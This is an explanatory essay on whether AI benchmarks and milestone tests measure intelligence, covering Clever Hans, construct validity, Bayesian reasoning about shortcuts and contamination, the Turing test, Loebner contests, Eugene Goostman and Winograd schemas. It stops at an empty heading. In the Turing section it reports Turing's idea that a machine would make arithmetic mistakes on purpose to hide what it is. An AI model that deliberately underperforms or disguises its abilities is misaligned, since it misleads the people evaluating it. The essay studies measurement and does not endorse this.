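# Do AI benchmarks and milestone tests measure general intelligence?

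## What a test must do to certify a skill

Researchers and the public judge what artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do mainly by benchmarks and milestone tests. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. A milestone test is one that people treat as proof, when a machine passes it, that machines have reached some ability, such as holding a conversation or using common sense. Researchers have proposed such tests since 1950, and machines have passed many of them. Each time, people have argued over whether the machine had the ability or had found some other way to the right answers. Psychologists knew of this problem before there were computers, and one well-documented early case involved a horse.

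### Clever Hans

In 1904 Mr. von Osten, a former mathematics teacher in Berlin, exhibited a horse called Hans that tapped out the answers to sums with a hoof, picked out written words and identified musical notes. Hans also did this for strangers when his owner was absent. That September, a commission of thirteen men, including a circus manager, looked for tricks and found none. Many readers took the report to mean that the horse could think, although the commission had only checked for cheating.

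*Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911) describes the experiments that settled whether the horse Hans could read numbers and add. Pfungst, a psychologist, gave Hans the same kinds of problem with a questioner who knew the answer and with nobody present who knew it. He alternated the two conditions so that fatigue could not explain the failures. When shown number cards, Hans tapped the right number in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew it and in 8% of 49 trials when nobody did. For addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could have known the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right this way, and 29 of 31 when the men repeated them knowing the totals.

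Tests with large blinders then showed that Hans relied on seeing the questioner. He got 89% of the answers right when the questioner was in view and 6% when the questioner was hidden. Pfungst eventually spotted the cue. After posing a problem, the questioner would lean forward very slightly, and Hans would begin to tap. At the right count, the questioner's head would jerk up slightly, and Hans would stop. The questioners didn't know they were doing this. Once Pfungst could make the movements on purpose, he could get any answer he liked.

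Asking Hans more sums in the ordinary way would not have uncovered this, because he would have kept getting them right. The evidence came from changing the conditions so that he could succeed only by counting. Partly changing the conditions misled people. When Hans wore smaller blinders that he could sometimes see past, he still answered 50% of one experimenter's questions correctly, and a Berlin newspaper reported that he could manage with his eyes covered.

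### Constructs and validity

In this case, counting was the construct, the ability that a test's makers want to measure but cannot observe directly. Watching the questioner's head was a shortcut, a way to get the right answer on the test without using that ability. Contamination gives machines another shortcut. A system is contaminated when its training data contains test questions or answers, or close copies of them, and it can then reproduce an answer without working it out.

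Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a test score as a measure of its construct. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to AI by treating a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for some "phenomenon". In GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give a short answer, and the metric is an exact match with the correct one. The metric records only whether answers match, so concluding that a system can reason requires further argument. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. This can happen because the systems have acquired the construct or because they have all found the same shortcut, so saturation alone does not establish that they can reason.

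The term "construct validity" comes from American psychological testing. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) deals with traits that have no agreed standard for measuring them. An employer who uses a block puzzle to choose workers doesn't need to know what the puzzle measures, as long as the scores predict good work. But a psychologist who says that a questionnaire measures proneness to anxiety is making a larger claim, which no single outcome can confirm.

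Cronbach and Meehl's example starts with a correlation of 0.50 between scores on such a questionnaire and how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The questionnaire could measure anxiety or academic ambition, and the psychologist can check the different predictions that follow from each interpretation. If the scores also correlate with friends' ratings of tenseness (0.45) and with how far painful electric shocks disrupt a person's thinking (0.55), but hardly at all with social class or career aims, that strengthens the case for anxiety over ambition. Cronbach and Meehl called the web of such relations, among constructs and between constructs and behaviour, a nomological network, and nobody can test for a construct that lacks one.

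Validity on this account comes in degrees, and a researcher can sometimes put bounds on it. Suppose a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, which the tester's definition of creativity excludes. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variance in common, so at least 16% of the reliable variation in scores has nothing to do with creativity. Suppose the test also correlates at 0.60 with a laboratory problem that takes some creativity. Creativity then tentatively accounts for at least 36% of the reliable variation, which puts the true share between 36% and 84%.

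Another way to check a test is to coach pupils and see what improves, and this is easy to apply to machines. The test may well measure intellectual functioning if lessons improve a pupil's schoolwork along with the test score, but it measures it poorly if only the score rises. Cronbach and Meehl also recommended watching people work through the items, because a low mark in mathematics means something different when the errors come from misreading the questions.

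In 1923, the psychologist Edwin Boring defined intelligence as whatever intelligence tests measure, which removes any distinction between scoring well on those tests and being intelligent. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) treats this definition as less facetious than it sounds. Under it, however, a high score by itself implies nothing about what the test-taker will do outside the test, and people who announce that a machine has passed a milestone nearly always mean to imply something about what it will do elsewhere.

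Messick's 1995 paper *Validity of Psychological Assessment* divides threats to validity into two kinds. The first, construct underrepresentation, occurs when a test covers too little of the construct, the skill or trait it is meant to measure. Bean and colleagues give the example of an AI benchmark that reuses questions from a mathematics exam taken without calculators. The examiners chose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a good score would not predict performance on larger numbers. The second, construct-irrelevant variance, occurs when something other than the construct affects scores. A history test written in difficult prose, for example, lowers the scores of weak readers. Scores can also be too high, which Messick calls "construct-irrelevant easiness", because the wording or format of an item contains stray clues or because some pupils already know a reading passage well. Messick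 was writing about people, but in AI benchmarks the stray clues correspond to shortcuts and the familiar passage to contamination.

As Messick conceded, people can disagree about what counts as irrelevant. Skill in explaining mathematics is irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but it is part of what a test of "mathematical power", a broader construct that American mathematics teachers had adopted, is meant to measure. Similarly, in some disputes over AI scores, one side sees a statistical trick with words where the other sees part of understanding language.

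### Why a test for people may not carry over to machines

Messick held that validity is a property of how people interpret a test score, not of the test itself. Whether an interpretation still holds for a new group of test-takers has to be checked with evidence each time, and machines differ from earlier test-takers more than any group Messick had in mind.

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, accepts strong chess play as good evidence of intelligence in a person, because people have to learn chess and the faculties they use to learn it would serve for learning much else. The inference fails for a chess program, because its makers can build the skill in directly or train the program on as much data as they can get. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, make a similar point about IQ tests, which assume that the test-taker is not a bundle of special-purpose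 routines for shape patterns, number series and verbal analogies. That assumption is obviously true of people and even of apes, but a machine could be exactly such a bundle and earn a respectable IQ while being nearly useless outside the test. Something close to this existed by the 1960s, when a researcher named Evans wrote ANALOGY, a program that solved geometric puzzles of the IQ-test kind. Chollet credits Evans, rather than the program, with solving them.

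The usual complaint against this reasoning is that it lets sceptics raise the standard each time a machine meets it. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, observed that whenever somebody got a computer to do something clever, critics replied that it was not thinking. Chollet answers that this complaint confuses the intelligence of the researchers with the program they made. He concludes that skill at a single task does not demonstrate intelligence in a machine unless the task is itself to learn new skills across a broad range. That is right if "demonstrates" means "proves", but a pass can still be evidence of intelligence. The strength of that evidence depends on how the machine acquired the skill, which we can usually take for granted with people.

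Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, state the difficulty in the language of measurement. Let X_i be the score on item i of a test and ξ the hidden trait. The standard model is

X_i = α_i + λ_i ξ + ε_i

where α_i is the item's baseline, λ_i (its "loading") is how strongly the item reflects the trait, and ε_i is noise. Test makers estimate these quantities from the answers of a particular human population, say English-speaking adults. Comparing the scores of two groups then requires measurement invariance:

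F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Among test-takers with the same level y of the trait, the distribution F of answers must not depend on their group g. If an item reflects the trait strongly in people and weakly in language models, equal scores no longer mean equal levels of the trait. Sühr and colleagues point out that nobody concludes a robot is dead when a heart-rate monitor strapped to its arm displays zero.

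Their examples from personality testing show how easily a model can resemble a person by accident. Human averages on a five-point scale tend to fall near the middle. Because personality questionnaires score some items in reverse, a model that always picks the same option can also average near the middle and look like an ordinary person.

A possible reply is that language models may have absorbed human traits from the enormous body of human writing they learn from. According to *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (2023), much of the work that gives psychological tests to AI relies on this assumption, but nobody knows which human constructs the systems represent, or whether those constructs affect their behaviour as they affect ours. Sühr and colleagues want researchers to stop evaluating AI with human tests altogether, but their argument only supports a ban on treating the scores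 as measures of human traits until someone has checked for invariance. They themselves accept that comparing people and models on the same test can be informative.

### How much a pass is worth

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, puts a number on the damage a shortcut does:

P(skill | pass) = P(pass | skill) × P(skill) / P(pass)

In a hypothetical example, there is a 10% chance before the test that a system has the skill, and a skilled system passes 95% of the time. Out of 1,000 such systems, 100 would have the skill and 900 would not.

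| | Unskilled systems pass 5% of the time | A shortcut lets them pass 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled systems that pass | 95 | 95 |
| Unskilled systems that pass | 45 | 450 |
| Chance that a passing system has the skill | 95/140, about 68% | 95/545, about 17% |

Skilled systems do equally well in both columns, and a pass looks the same in both. The columns differ only in how often systems without the skill pass, and people usually don't know that rate when they hear that a machine has passed a test. A horse that could not read numbers answered correctly 98% of the time when the questioner knew the answer, so his correct answers were no evidence that he could read them.

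Making the test fairer to skilled systems hardly helps. If all 100 of them passed, the 17% would rise only to 18%. Failures, on the other hand, keep their value: in the shortcut column 5 skilled and 450 unskilled systems fail, so a system that fails has about a 1% chance of having the skill. A test can be good enough to refute a claim and far too weak to support one. (This holds only while skilled systems seldom fail, so construct-irrelevant difficulty would spoil it.)

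A second test adds little evidence of skill unless it closes the shortcut that the first left open. If the 545 passing systems take a new version that closes the shortcut, so that unskilled systems again pass 5% of the time, about 90 skilled and 23 unskilled systems will pass. The probability that a passing system has the skill then rises to 80%. If the new version leaves the shortcut open, all 450 unskilled systems may pass again, and the probability stays at about 17%. Pfungst's trials closed the shortcut by using questioners who did not know the answers.

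Two people can also disagree about what a pass shows without either making a mistake, if they started with different estimates of the chance that the system has the skill. Someone who started at 50% instead of 10% would be at about 66% after a pass on the shortcut test.

The pass rate of unskilled systems also changes once a test becomes famous. Chollet notes that on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, the winning models often fit the contest so closely that nobody can use them on the real version of the problem. A test may start in the left-hand column and move to the right-hand one as people build systems to beat it.

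### What "general intelligence" could mean

The arithmetic works only if everyone knows which skill is being tested, and with general intelligence they don't. Chollet reports that when researchers in 1986 asked two dozen prominent psychologists to define intelligence, the answers all differed somewhat. Four meanings matter most for testing machines, and each would need a different kind of test.

The oldest definition of general intelligence is statistical. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman gathered several rough estimates of schoolchildren's intelligence instead of deciding in advance which mental activity counted as intelligence. He used their examination ranks, the same ranks corrected for age, their teachers' impressions of who was bright, and their common sense out of school, for which he interviewed the oldest child in the village group about the others. He then calculated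 how these rankings correlated with one another and with tests of the senses. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and Spearman attributed this to a general factor, or *g*, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many different tests. To apply this definition to machines, a tester must give a varied set of tests to a large population of systems and show that the scores rise and fall together. One system's result on one test cannot reveal a general factor. An IQ-style score would have a further drawback for machines, according to Legg and Hutter, because it ranks a test-taker against a group, and the group of machines changes with every advance in technology.

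Legg and Hutter's own definition, which they distilled from a large collection of earlier ones, is the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) connects it with AIXI, an idealised rational agent that Hutter had proposed in 2000. The formal version is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, and K is the length of the shortest computer program that produces the environment. The sum covers every environment that a computer could in principle generate and gives the simplest ones the most weight. A test based on this definition would put a system through a large sample of interactive simulations, where its actions change what happens next, and add up the weighted results. Nobody can compute K in general, so the tester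 must find a substitute. The definition also places no conditions on how the agent works inside. This does no harm over the full sum, which leaves out no environment where a shortcut could fail. But any real test is a finite sample, so a system could again score well through shortcuts that fail in environments outside the sample.

Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much practice it had. A test of this ability must use tasks that are new to both the system and its developers, because developers who know the tasks can solve them for the system.

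Finally, people use "general intelligence" to mean breadth of human-level ability. In a strict version, Bringsjord and Schimanski would call a machine intelligent if and only if it does very well on every recognised and validated intelligence test for people. They later added tests of artistic creativity and mechanical ability, among others. A tester would need a long list of human tasks, with human scores to compare against. Legg and Hutter object that this only shifts the difficulty to deciding what belongs on the list. Each test on the list may also measure something different in a machine than it does in a person.

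The same test-taker can seem intelligent by one of these meanings and not by the other. Legg and Hutter ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child has a much narrower range of abilities but may be readier to learn. A machine trained on vast amounts of data can give expert answers in dozens of subjects, but those answers don't show how well it would play a newly invented game.

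## The Turing test and the contests built on it, 1950 to 2014

The best-known milestone test for machines is the Turing test, a typed conversation proposed by the British mathematician Alan Turing in 1950. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) starts from the question "Can machines think?" but replaces it with a question about a game. Answering the original question would require definitions of "machine" and "think". If those came from ordinary usage, an opinion poll could settle the matter, which Turing thought absurd.

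### The imitation game

The game begins with a man and a woman in one room and an interrogator in another, who exchanges typed messages with them and has to work out which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help, although he can copy anything she says to prove who she is. A machine then takes the man's part, and Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. Later in the paper, a man takes the woman's part. Most people have since understood the game in a simpler form, in which a judge talks to one person and one machine and has to say which is which.

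Typing hides the players' bodies and voices, and free questioning lets the interrogator bring up almost any subject. Turing's sample questions ask for a sonnet, a sum and a chess move. The player declines to write the sonnet, then takes thirty seconds to add 34957 to 70764 and answers 105621 instead of 105721. Turing doesn't comment on the error there, but later explains that a machine playing the game would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose, because its accuracy would give it away. To do well, a machine therefore needs some skill at hiding what it is, which has little to do with thinking.

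Turing admitted that a machine might think very differently from a person and lose the game for that reason. He called this objection very strong but replied that it would not matter if some machine did play the game well. He was offering a sufficient condition for intelligence, so a machine that failed might still be intelligent.

Turing's best argument for the test compares it with an oral examination, which teachers use to find out whether a pupil understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". In his example, an examiner asks a sonnet's author why the first line compares someone to a summer's day rather than a spring day. The author answers that "a spring day" wouldn't scan, and that "a winter's day" would, but nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner then points out that Christmas is a winter's day. Each question depends on the previous answer, so someone who had only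 memorised the poem would soon be stuck. The oral examination is a good example of an adversarial test, one whose makers choose the judges or the questions to expose a system's weaknesses.

### A forecast and a claim

Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, computers with about a billion bits of storage (some 125 megabytes) would play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. He believed that by the end of the century, people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted.

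A judge who guesses is right half the time, so Turing's forecast allows judges to do clearly better than guessing. The forecast is separate from his claim that a machine which plays well is intelligent. *The Turing Test*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treats the forecast as an empirical question and the claim as a conceptual one. Turing could have been wrong about the date and right about the test, or the reverse. He set no pass mark, conversation length or number of trials for the claim. The closest his paper comes to a standard is the comparison with the game played by a man and a woman, and nobody knows what error rate that would give. Organisers and journalists later took the forecast's figures, five minutes and 30% of judges deceived, as the definition of a pass.

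### A machine that looks up its replies

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block attacked the claim that passing the Turing test shows intelligence. He thought it silly for a machine's intelligence to depend on how gullible its judges are, so he first revised the test to remove the judge. In his version, a system has conversational intelligence if it can reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He then described a machine that could do this but had no intelligence.

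A person can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite. Block imagined a huge team of programmers who record every conversation in which one party always replies sensibly. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds all the recordings that begin with it, picks one at random and types the second sentence. When the judge responds, the machine finds the recordings that begin with those three sentences and types the fourth, and so on for an hour. The machine, Block wrote, "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. Block compared the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's games are brilliant, but we can't judge from them how well he plays chess.

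No question could expose this shortcut, since the programmers have already covered every question. The obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block himself estimated that if an hour's conversation contains a hundred sentences, each chosen from 10^15 meaningful ones, there are 10^1500 possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe.

The Harvard computer scientist Stuart Shieber worked out how long a test such a machine could survive. The calculations for Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines*, use the formula

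t = log₂(α r³) / β

where t is the length of the test, r is the radius of the machine's memory, α is how densely the memory stores information and β is how much information the conversation carries per second. Shieber put β at about 16.7 bits, from 200 words a minute at 5 bits a word. Each extra second therefore multiplies the number of possible conversations by about 100,000.

He generously assumed that the machine could store one bit in every Planck volume, a unit far smaller than any known particle. A memory the size of the universe would then last about 37 seconds. If the universe were ten times older, and larger to match, the machine would last 0.6 seconds longer. Because signals take time to cross the memory, a machine compact enough to answer before the test ends would last about 27 seconds. At a terabit per cubic centimetre, a memory with a radius of one mile would last less than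 six seconds.

By the same calculation, Turing's five-minute test would need about 10^1505 recordings. Block had pointed out that the programmers could save space by storing a branching tree with only one reply to each thing the judge might say. If the judge does half the talking, the tree would still need about 10^750 entries, far too many for Shieber's universe-sized memory, which holds fewer than 10^184 bits.

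Block answered that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a definition of intelligence. That answer works against a definition, but Turing probably wasn't offering one. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, quotes the philosophers Copeland and Proudfoot, who found no sign in Turing's writings that he claimed more than that a machine that does well in the actual world thinks. Block's machine doesn't threaten that claim, since no judge will ever meet one. McDermott himself doubts that the appeal to the actual world makes much difference, and he attacks a different part of Block's argument. He argues that if researchers had a working computer model of a human mind, and an automatic procedure turned it into a table by computing all its replies in advance, anyone willing to credit the model with mental states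 would need a reason to deny them to the table.

Block also had a fallback argument, which has held up better. People in long conversations misread things, lose interest and ramble, so a machine that only has to do as well as most people could pass with a few stored conversations and a "bag of tricks". By 1981, a program that worked by such tricks had existed for fifteen years.

### ELIZA

Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, described a program he had written at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that held typed conversations in the manner of a psychotherapist. ELIZA scans a sentence for keywords, which Weizenbaum had ranked, and works on the highest-ranking one it finds. Each keyword comes with patterns for cutting up the sentence and templates for building a reply from the pieces. One pattern for the keyword "you" is

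(0 YOU 0 ME)

where 0 stands for any number of words. It cuts "It seems that you hate me" into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". The matching template is

(WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU)

and the program puts the third piece where the 3 stands, which gives "What makes you think I hate you". It would do the same with any other words between "you" and "me", whatever they meant.

In Weizenbaum's sample conversation, a woman typed that her father was afraid of everybody. ELIZA found the keyword "father" and replied, "What else comes to your mind when you think of your father". She answered "Bullies", which was not a keyword. When the program finds no keyword, it either produces a stock remark or returns to something it has stored. This time it used something she had mentioned much earlier, and what looks like a therapist's insight was the result: it asked whether that had anything to do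 with "the fact that your boyfriend made you come here".

Weizenbaum had his program play a therapist because a therapist can appear to know nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the psychiatrist has some purpose in asking, and so reads intelligence into the reply. According to Block, Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to the program in private.

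ELIZA's users were not trying to catch it out, so this was not a Turing test. Block notes that it rarely fooled people for long if they set out to explore what it could do. A test of a later program, PARRY, came closer. The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby wrote PARRY to imitate a paranoid patient, and in 1972 he and his colleagues gave psychiatrists transcripts of conversations with the program and with real patients. The psychiatrists did no better than chance at picking out the program. They were experts, but paranoid patients often ignore questions and change the subject, so the program's failures looked like symptoms. Weizenbaum responded with a parody, a model of infantile autism that never replied to anything and could therefore run on a typewriter with no computer attached.

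### The first Loebner contest

Hugh Loebner, who made theatre equipment in New York, established the first formal contest based on Turing's game and put up its $1,500 prize. Grants from the National Science Foundation and the Sloan Foundation covered its running costs. The contest took place at the Computer Museum in Boston on 8 November 1991. The philosopher Daniel Dennett chaired the prize committee, which recruited ten judges through a newspaper advertisement and made sure that none had special expertise in computer science. Shieber (1994), who was one of the referees, describes the contest in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*.

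The committee knew that no program of the time could pass Turing's test, so it added two rules. Each program and hidden human had a single topic, which the judges had to keep to. The judges also had to talk as they naturally would to another person, without "trickery or guile". The second rule excluded the kind of questioning that Turing had relied on in his oral examination.

Six programs took part. Equipment failures reduced the number of hidden humans from four to two and shortened each conversation from about fifteen minutes to about seven. The programs' topics included Burgundy wines, dry martinis and second-grade school subjects. The two humans talked about Shakespeare and women's clothing. Each judge ranked all eight from least to most human and drew a line between those they thought were computers and those they thought were people.

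On average, the judges ranked both humans above all the programs, but five of the ten judged the winning program, by Joseph Weintraub, to be human. Its topic was "whimsical conversation", and it worked much as ELIZA had. When a judge mentioned the weather and asked for a joke, the program replied that "everybody talks about the weather but nobody seems to do much about it", then repeated the judge's own words with the pronouns changed. When another judge said they couldn't say they understood the question, it replied, "How do you know you can t say you understand the question", then repeated the rest of the judge's sentence word for word.

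Three judges mistook Cynthia Clay, who was answering questions about Shakespeare, for a computer. At least one of them thought no human could know so much about him. (Robert Epstein, the contest's organiser, counted two such judges.) On Shieber's figures, the judges mistook programs for humans about as often as they mistook humans for programs, in 8 of 60 verdicts (13%) and 3 of 20 (15%) respectively.

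The scoring may have added to these errors. The organisers had told the judges to expect at least two humans, and after the equipment failures there were exactly two. A judge who took Clay for a computer therefore had to label at least one program as human. Epstein replied that this requirement could have forced only two of the mistakes, and that three of the five judges who took Weintraub's program for a person had ranked it above at least one of the real people.

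Shieber's main explanation was the choice of topic. Weintraub had used a cheerful version of PARRY's trick. If a conversation is supposed to be whimsical, the judge expects irrelevant answers and takes an apt one as a sign of a person. At the press conference, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have unmasked his own program. Weintraub said he would type gibberish and see whether it came back later. He also suggested repeating the same question several times. Both methods would have broken the rule against trickery.

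### Springs or wings

Shieber thought the Loebner prize was a mistake. He argued that a prize can speed up a technology if it has a clear purpose and sets a task just beyond what people can already do. The Kremer prize for human-powered flight, set up in 1959, met both conditions, and a team won it in 1977. The Loebner prize met neither. Turing's reasoning depends on the judge being free to ask anything, so a contest with restricted questions can't establish intelligence even if a program wins every vote. The full test was also so far out of reach in 1991 that nobody could approach it by making a slightly better program each year.

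He illustrated the effect of those conditions by imagining a yearly prize for human-powered flight, founded in 1492, in Leonardo da Vinci's time. The first winner has big springs on his shoes, and everybody else spends the next year building bigger springs. Twenty-five years later, the head of the committee announces that there has been little progress in flight. Epstein had said much the same about AI after the 1991 contest. Studies of anatomy or of how birds fly, which would eventually lead to an aircraft, never win the prize.

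The two new rules also did not clearly make the task easier. The referees spent some time discussing what a judge might naturally ask about Washington. They considered a question about its zoos fine, but asking whether the city was bigger than a breadbasket was a trick. A question about marmosets seemed odd unless it was about marmosets in the Washington zoo. During the contest, a judge asked Clay why people called the politician Mario Cuomo "Hamlet on the Hudson", and the referees could not agree whether the question was about Shakespeare.

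Loebner answered in *Why a Loebner Prize* that people had discussed Turing's test for decades without anyone holding one. He had insisted on a prize every year so that entrants could count on it and take on long projects, and he hoped that the poor quality of the early winners would encourage others to enter. As for the springs, he replied that an early effort to fly on them might at least have produced better coaches, since the mail coach to Vienna had hurt Mozart's backside in 1781. In a letter to Salon (2003), he defended the test more modestly as "one measure of intelligence".

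Research aimed at one thing often produces another, so the point about Mozart is fair. The argument about the annual prize is weaker, because someone working on a ten-year project wins nothing until it beats that year's best collection of tricks. The later contests mostly support Shieber's view. Weintraub won again in 1992 with the same approach, this time on the topic "men vs. women". Jason Hutchens, who entered two programs in 1996, called his account of the contest *How to Pass the Turing Test by Cheating* (Hutchens, 1997). As late as 2018, one program answered a request for consent to record the conversation with "really, tell me more" (Martin, 2018, *AISB Loebner Prize 2018 Finalist Selection Transcripts*). The language models that did well in controlled Turing tests in the 2020s came from research unrelated to the prize.

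### Bronze, silver and gold

The prize eventually had three levels. Bronze, worth about $2,000 to $3,000 in most years, went to the most human-like program in the annual contest, regardless of quality. Silver, worth $25,000, was for a program that passed in text alone. Gold, worth $100,000, was for one that could also handle sound and images, and awarding it would end the contest. TechNewsWorld reported that silver required fooling half the judges. When each judge compares one person with one program, a program that can't be told apart from a person should fool about half of them, so this is a much stricter standard than the 30% in Turing's forecast. Forecasters later used the silver prize as a milestone for general AI.

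Loebner himself added the requirement for sound and images. In an email, *Re: Turing Test question*, Loebner (2001) wrote that Turing had meant his test to be more general than people realised, and that he would have liked to include robotics as well. By then the members of the prize committee had all resigned together. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had announced a mock prize, the "Minsky Loebner Prize Revocation Prize" (Salon, 2003).

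The organisers fixed some of the faults of the 1991 contest. They dropped the restriction on topics by 1995, and by 1998 half the judges were AI experts. The hidden humans remained hard to control. In Turing's game the human player tries to help the interrogator. At the 2001 contest, however, the International Herald Tribune (2001) reported that a judge remarked on a player's mistakes and asked if it was feeling all right, and the player, who was human, replied "I need oil". One of the judges wondered whether the humans were imitating computers to catch her out.

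In 2019 the organisers replaced the panel of judges with a public vote and removed the human competitors, so the contest was no longer a Turing test. It did not take place again, and nobody ever won silver or gold.

### Eugene Goostman

In 2014 the University of Reading held a separate event at the Royal Society in London. According to The American Conservative's *The Turing Test Gimmick*, thirty judges held five-minute typed conversations, and a third of them took a program called Eugene Goostman for a human. Because this was above 30%, news outlets reported that a machine had passed the Turing test.

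Goostman's makers presented it as a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine writing in a foreign language. A judge could blame odd grammar on his English, gaps in his knowledge on his age, and sudden changes of subject on both. Turing's rules don't forbid this, and the player in his own example avoids writing a sonnet by saying that it never could write poetry. But that player still attempts the sum and the chess problem, while a persona like Goostman's gives the program an excuse for almost any failure, which makes a pass weaker evidence of skill.

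The number of judges was also small for a result so close to the pass mark. Ten out of thirty gives a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 51% for the true rate. A program that fooled people only a quarter of the time, as the chatbot Elbot did at the 2008 Loebner contest, would do at least this well in about one event in five. Goostman had already been one of the four Loebner finalists in 2005, according to *It's That Time of Year Again* (Stern, 2005).

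At most, the 2014 event suggests that Turing's forecast came true about fourteen years late, for a program whose persona made its mistakes unusually easy to excuse. It is very weak evidence that Goostman was intelligent, and comparison with earlier results makes it weaker still.

| Program | Judges | Conversation | Topic or persona | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARRY, 1972 | Psychiatrists | Transcripts, with no questions of their own | Paranoid patient | Judges did no better than chance |
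| Weintraub's program, 1991 | 10 members of the public | About 7 minutes, no trick questions | "Whimsical conversation" | 5 of 10 judges fooled |
| Elbot, 2008 | Contest panel | 5 minutes | Open | A quarter of judges fooled |
| Eugene Goostman, 2014 | 30 | 5 minutes | 13-year-old writing in a foreign language | A third of judges fooled |

These scores depend on the machines, but just as much on who the judges were, how long they had, what they could ask and whom they thought they were talking to. No two of these events had the same conditions. If the scores measured the machines alone, they would show that conversation programs got worse between 1972 and 2014, and that Goostman was worse than a program that repeated its judges' sentences back to them.

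## Winograd schemas: how they were designed and how machines passed them, 2011 to 2019

In 2011 Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed a replacement for the Turing test that needs no judges or conversation. The machine reads a sentence or two and answers a multiple-choice question about what a pronoun refers to. *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012), by Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, sets out the proposal in full.

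"The Winograd Schema Challenge" agrees with Turing that behaviour is what counts and that typed English is enough to display it, but it objects to his imitation game. A machine has to invent an identity to answer a question like "How tall are you?", and the paper argues that it should be able to show that it thinks without pretending to be somebody. Conversation also lets a machine avoid answering. The paper describes transcripts from the Loebner competition, a version of the Turing test, as containing puns, jokes, quotations and emotional outbursts, everything "except clear and direct answers to questions". Two judges reading the same transcript could still disagree. Multiple-choice questions avoid these problems because a computer can mark the answers and a joke earns nothing.

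They also considered an existing test called recognising textual entailment, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. Its weakness was that people disagree about what "follows" means. If a news report says the police have recovered Munch's *The Scream*, it doesn't logically follow that the painting was worth more than $1,000, but almost anyone would say it was.

### The trophy and the suitcase

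The best-known of Levesque's questions begins, "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." The machine has to say which object is too big. The answer is the trophy, but it becomes the suitcase if "big" is changed to "small". A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences like these, which differ in a word or two that changes what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. Levesque named it after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained the example "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Changing "feared" to "advocated" makes "they" refer to the demonstrators instead of the councilmen.

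A test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random. A program that always picks the noun nearest to the pronoun will answer "the suitcase" to both versions, so it has a 50% chance of being right, the same as guessing. This is true of any rule that ignores the word that changes. A person gets both versions right by knowing that an object won't fit in a container if the object is too large or the container too small.

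This design doesn't stop shortcuts that use the changing word itself, so Levesque and colleagues added three rules. The sentences must be so easy that a reader doesn't notice any ambiguity. "Frank was jealous when Bill said that he was the winner" is clear, but with "pleased" either man could have won. The meanings of individual words must not give the answer away, as they do in "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant", where a program could answer from "women", "pills" and "pregnant" alone. And the sentences must be "Google-proof", meaning that no obvious statistical test on a large body of text would reliably find the answer. A sentence in which a racecar passes a school bus because "it was going so fast" breaks this rule because "racecar" and "fast" often occur together, so the researchers replaced the racecar with a delivery truck.

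The third rule was the weakest. In their retrospective, *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), Kocijan, Davis, Morgenstern and two colleagues admit that nobody had specified which body of text to search or how. Google's counts change over time and between users. Even when searching for two words that occur together doesn't reveal the answer, a program that has learned more complicated patterns from the same text can still find it.

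Levesque and colleagues made two claims about what passing the test would show. The stronger was that anything that answers a series of these questions correctly is, with very high probability, thinking in the full sense in which people think. They preferred to defend the weaker claim, that it is behaving in a way that would show thinking in a person. Both claims leave open whether the machine reached the answers in the way a person does. Chollet later raised the same difficulty about chess. Levesque and colleagues expected that a successful program would need explicit knowledge of space, time, emotions and social life, but their rules allowed any method, and they accepted that statistics might work better.

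### Early warnings

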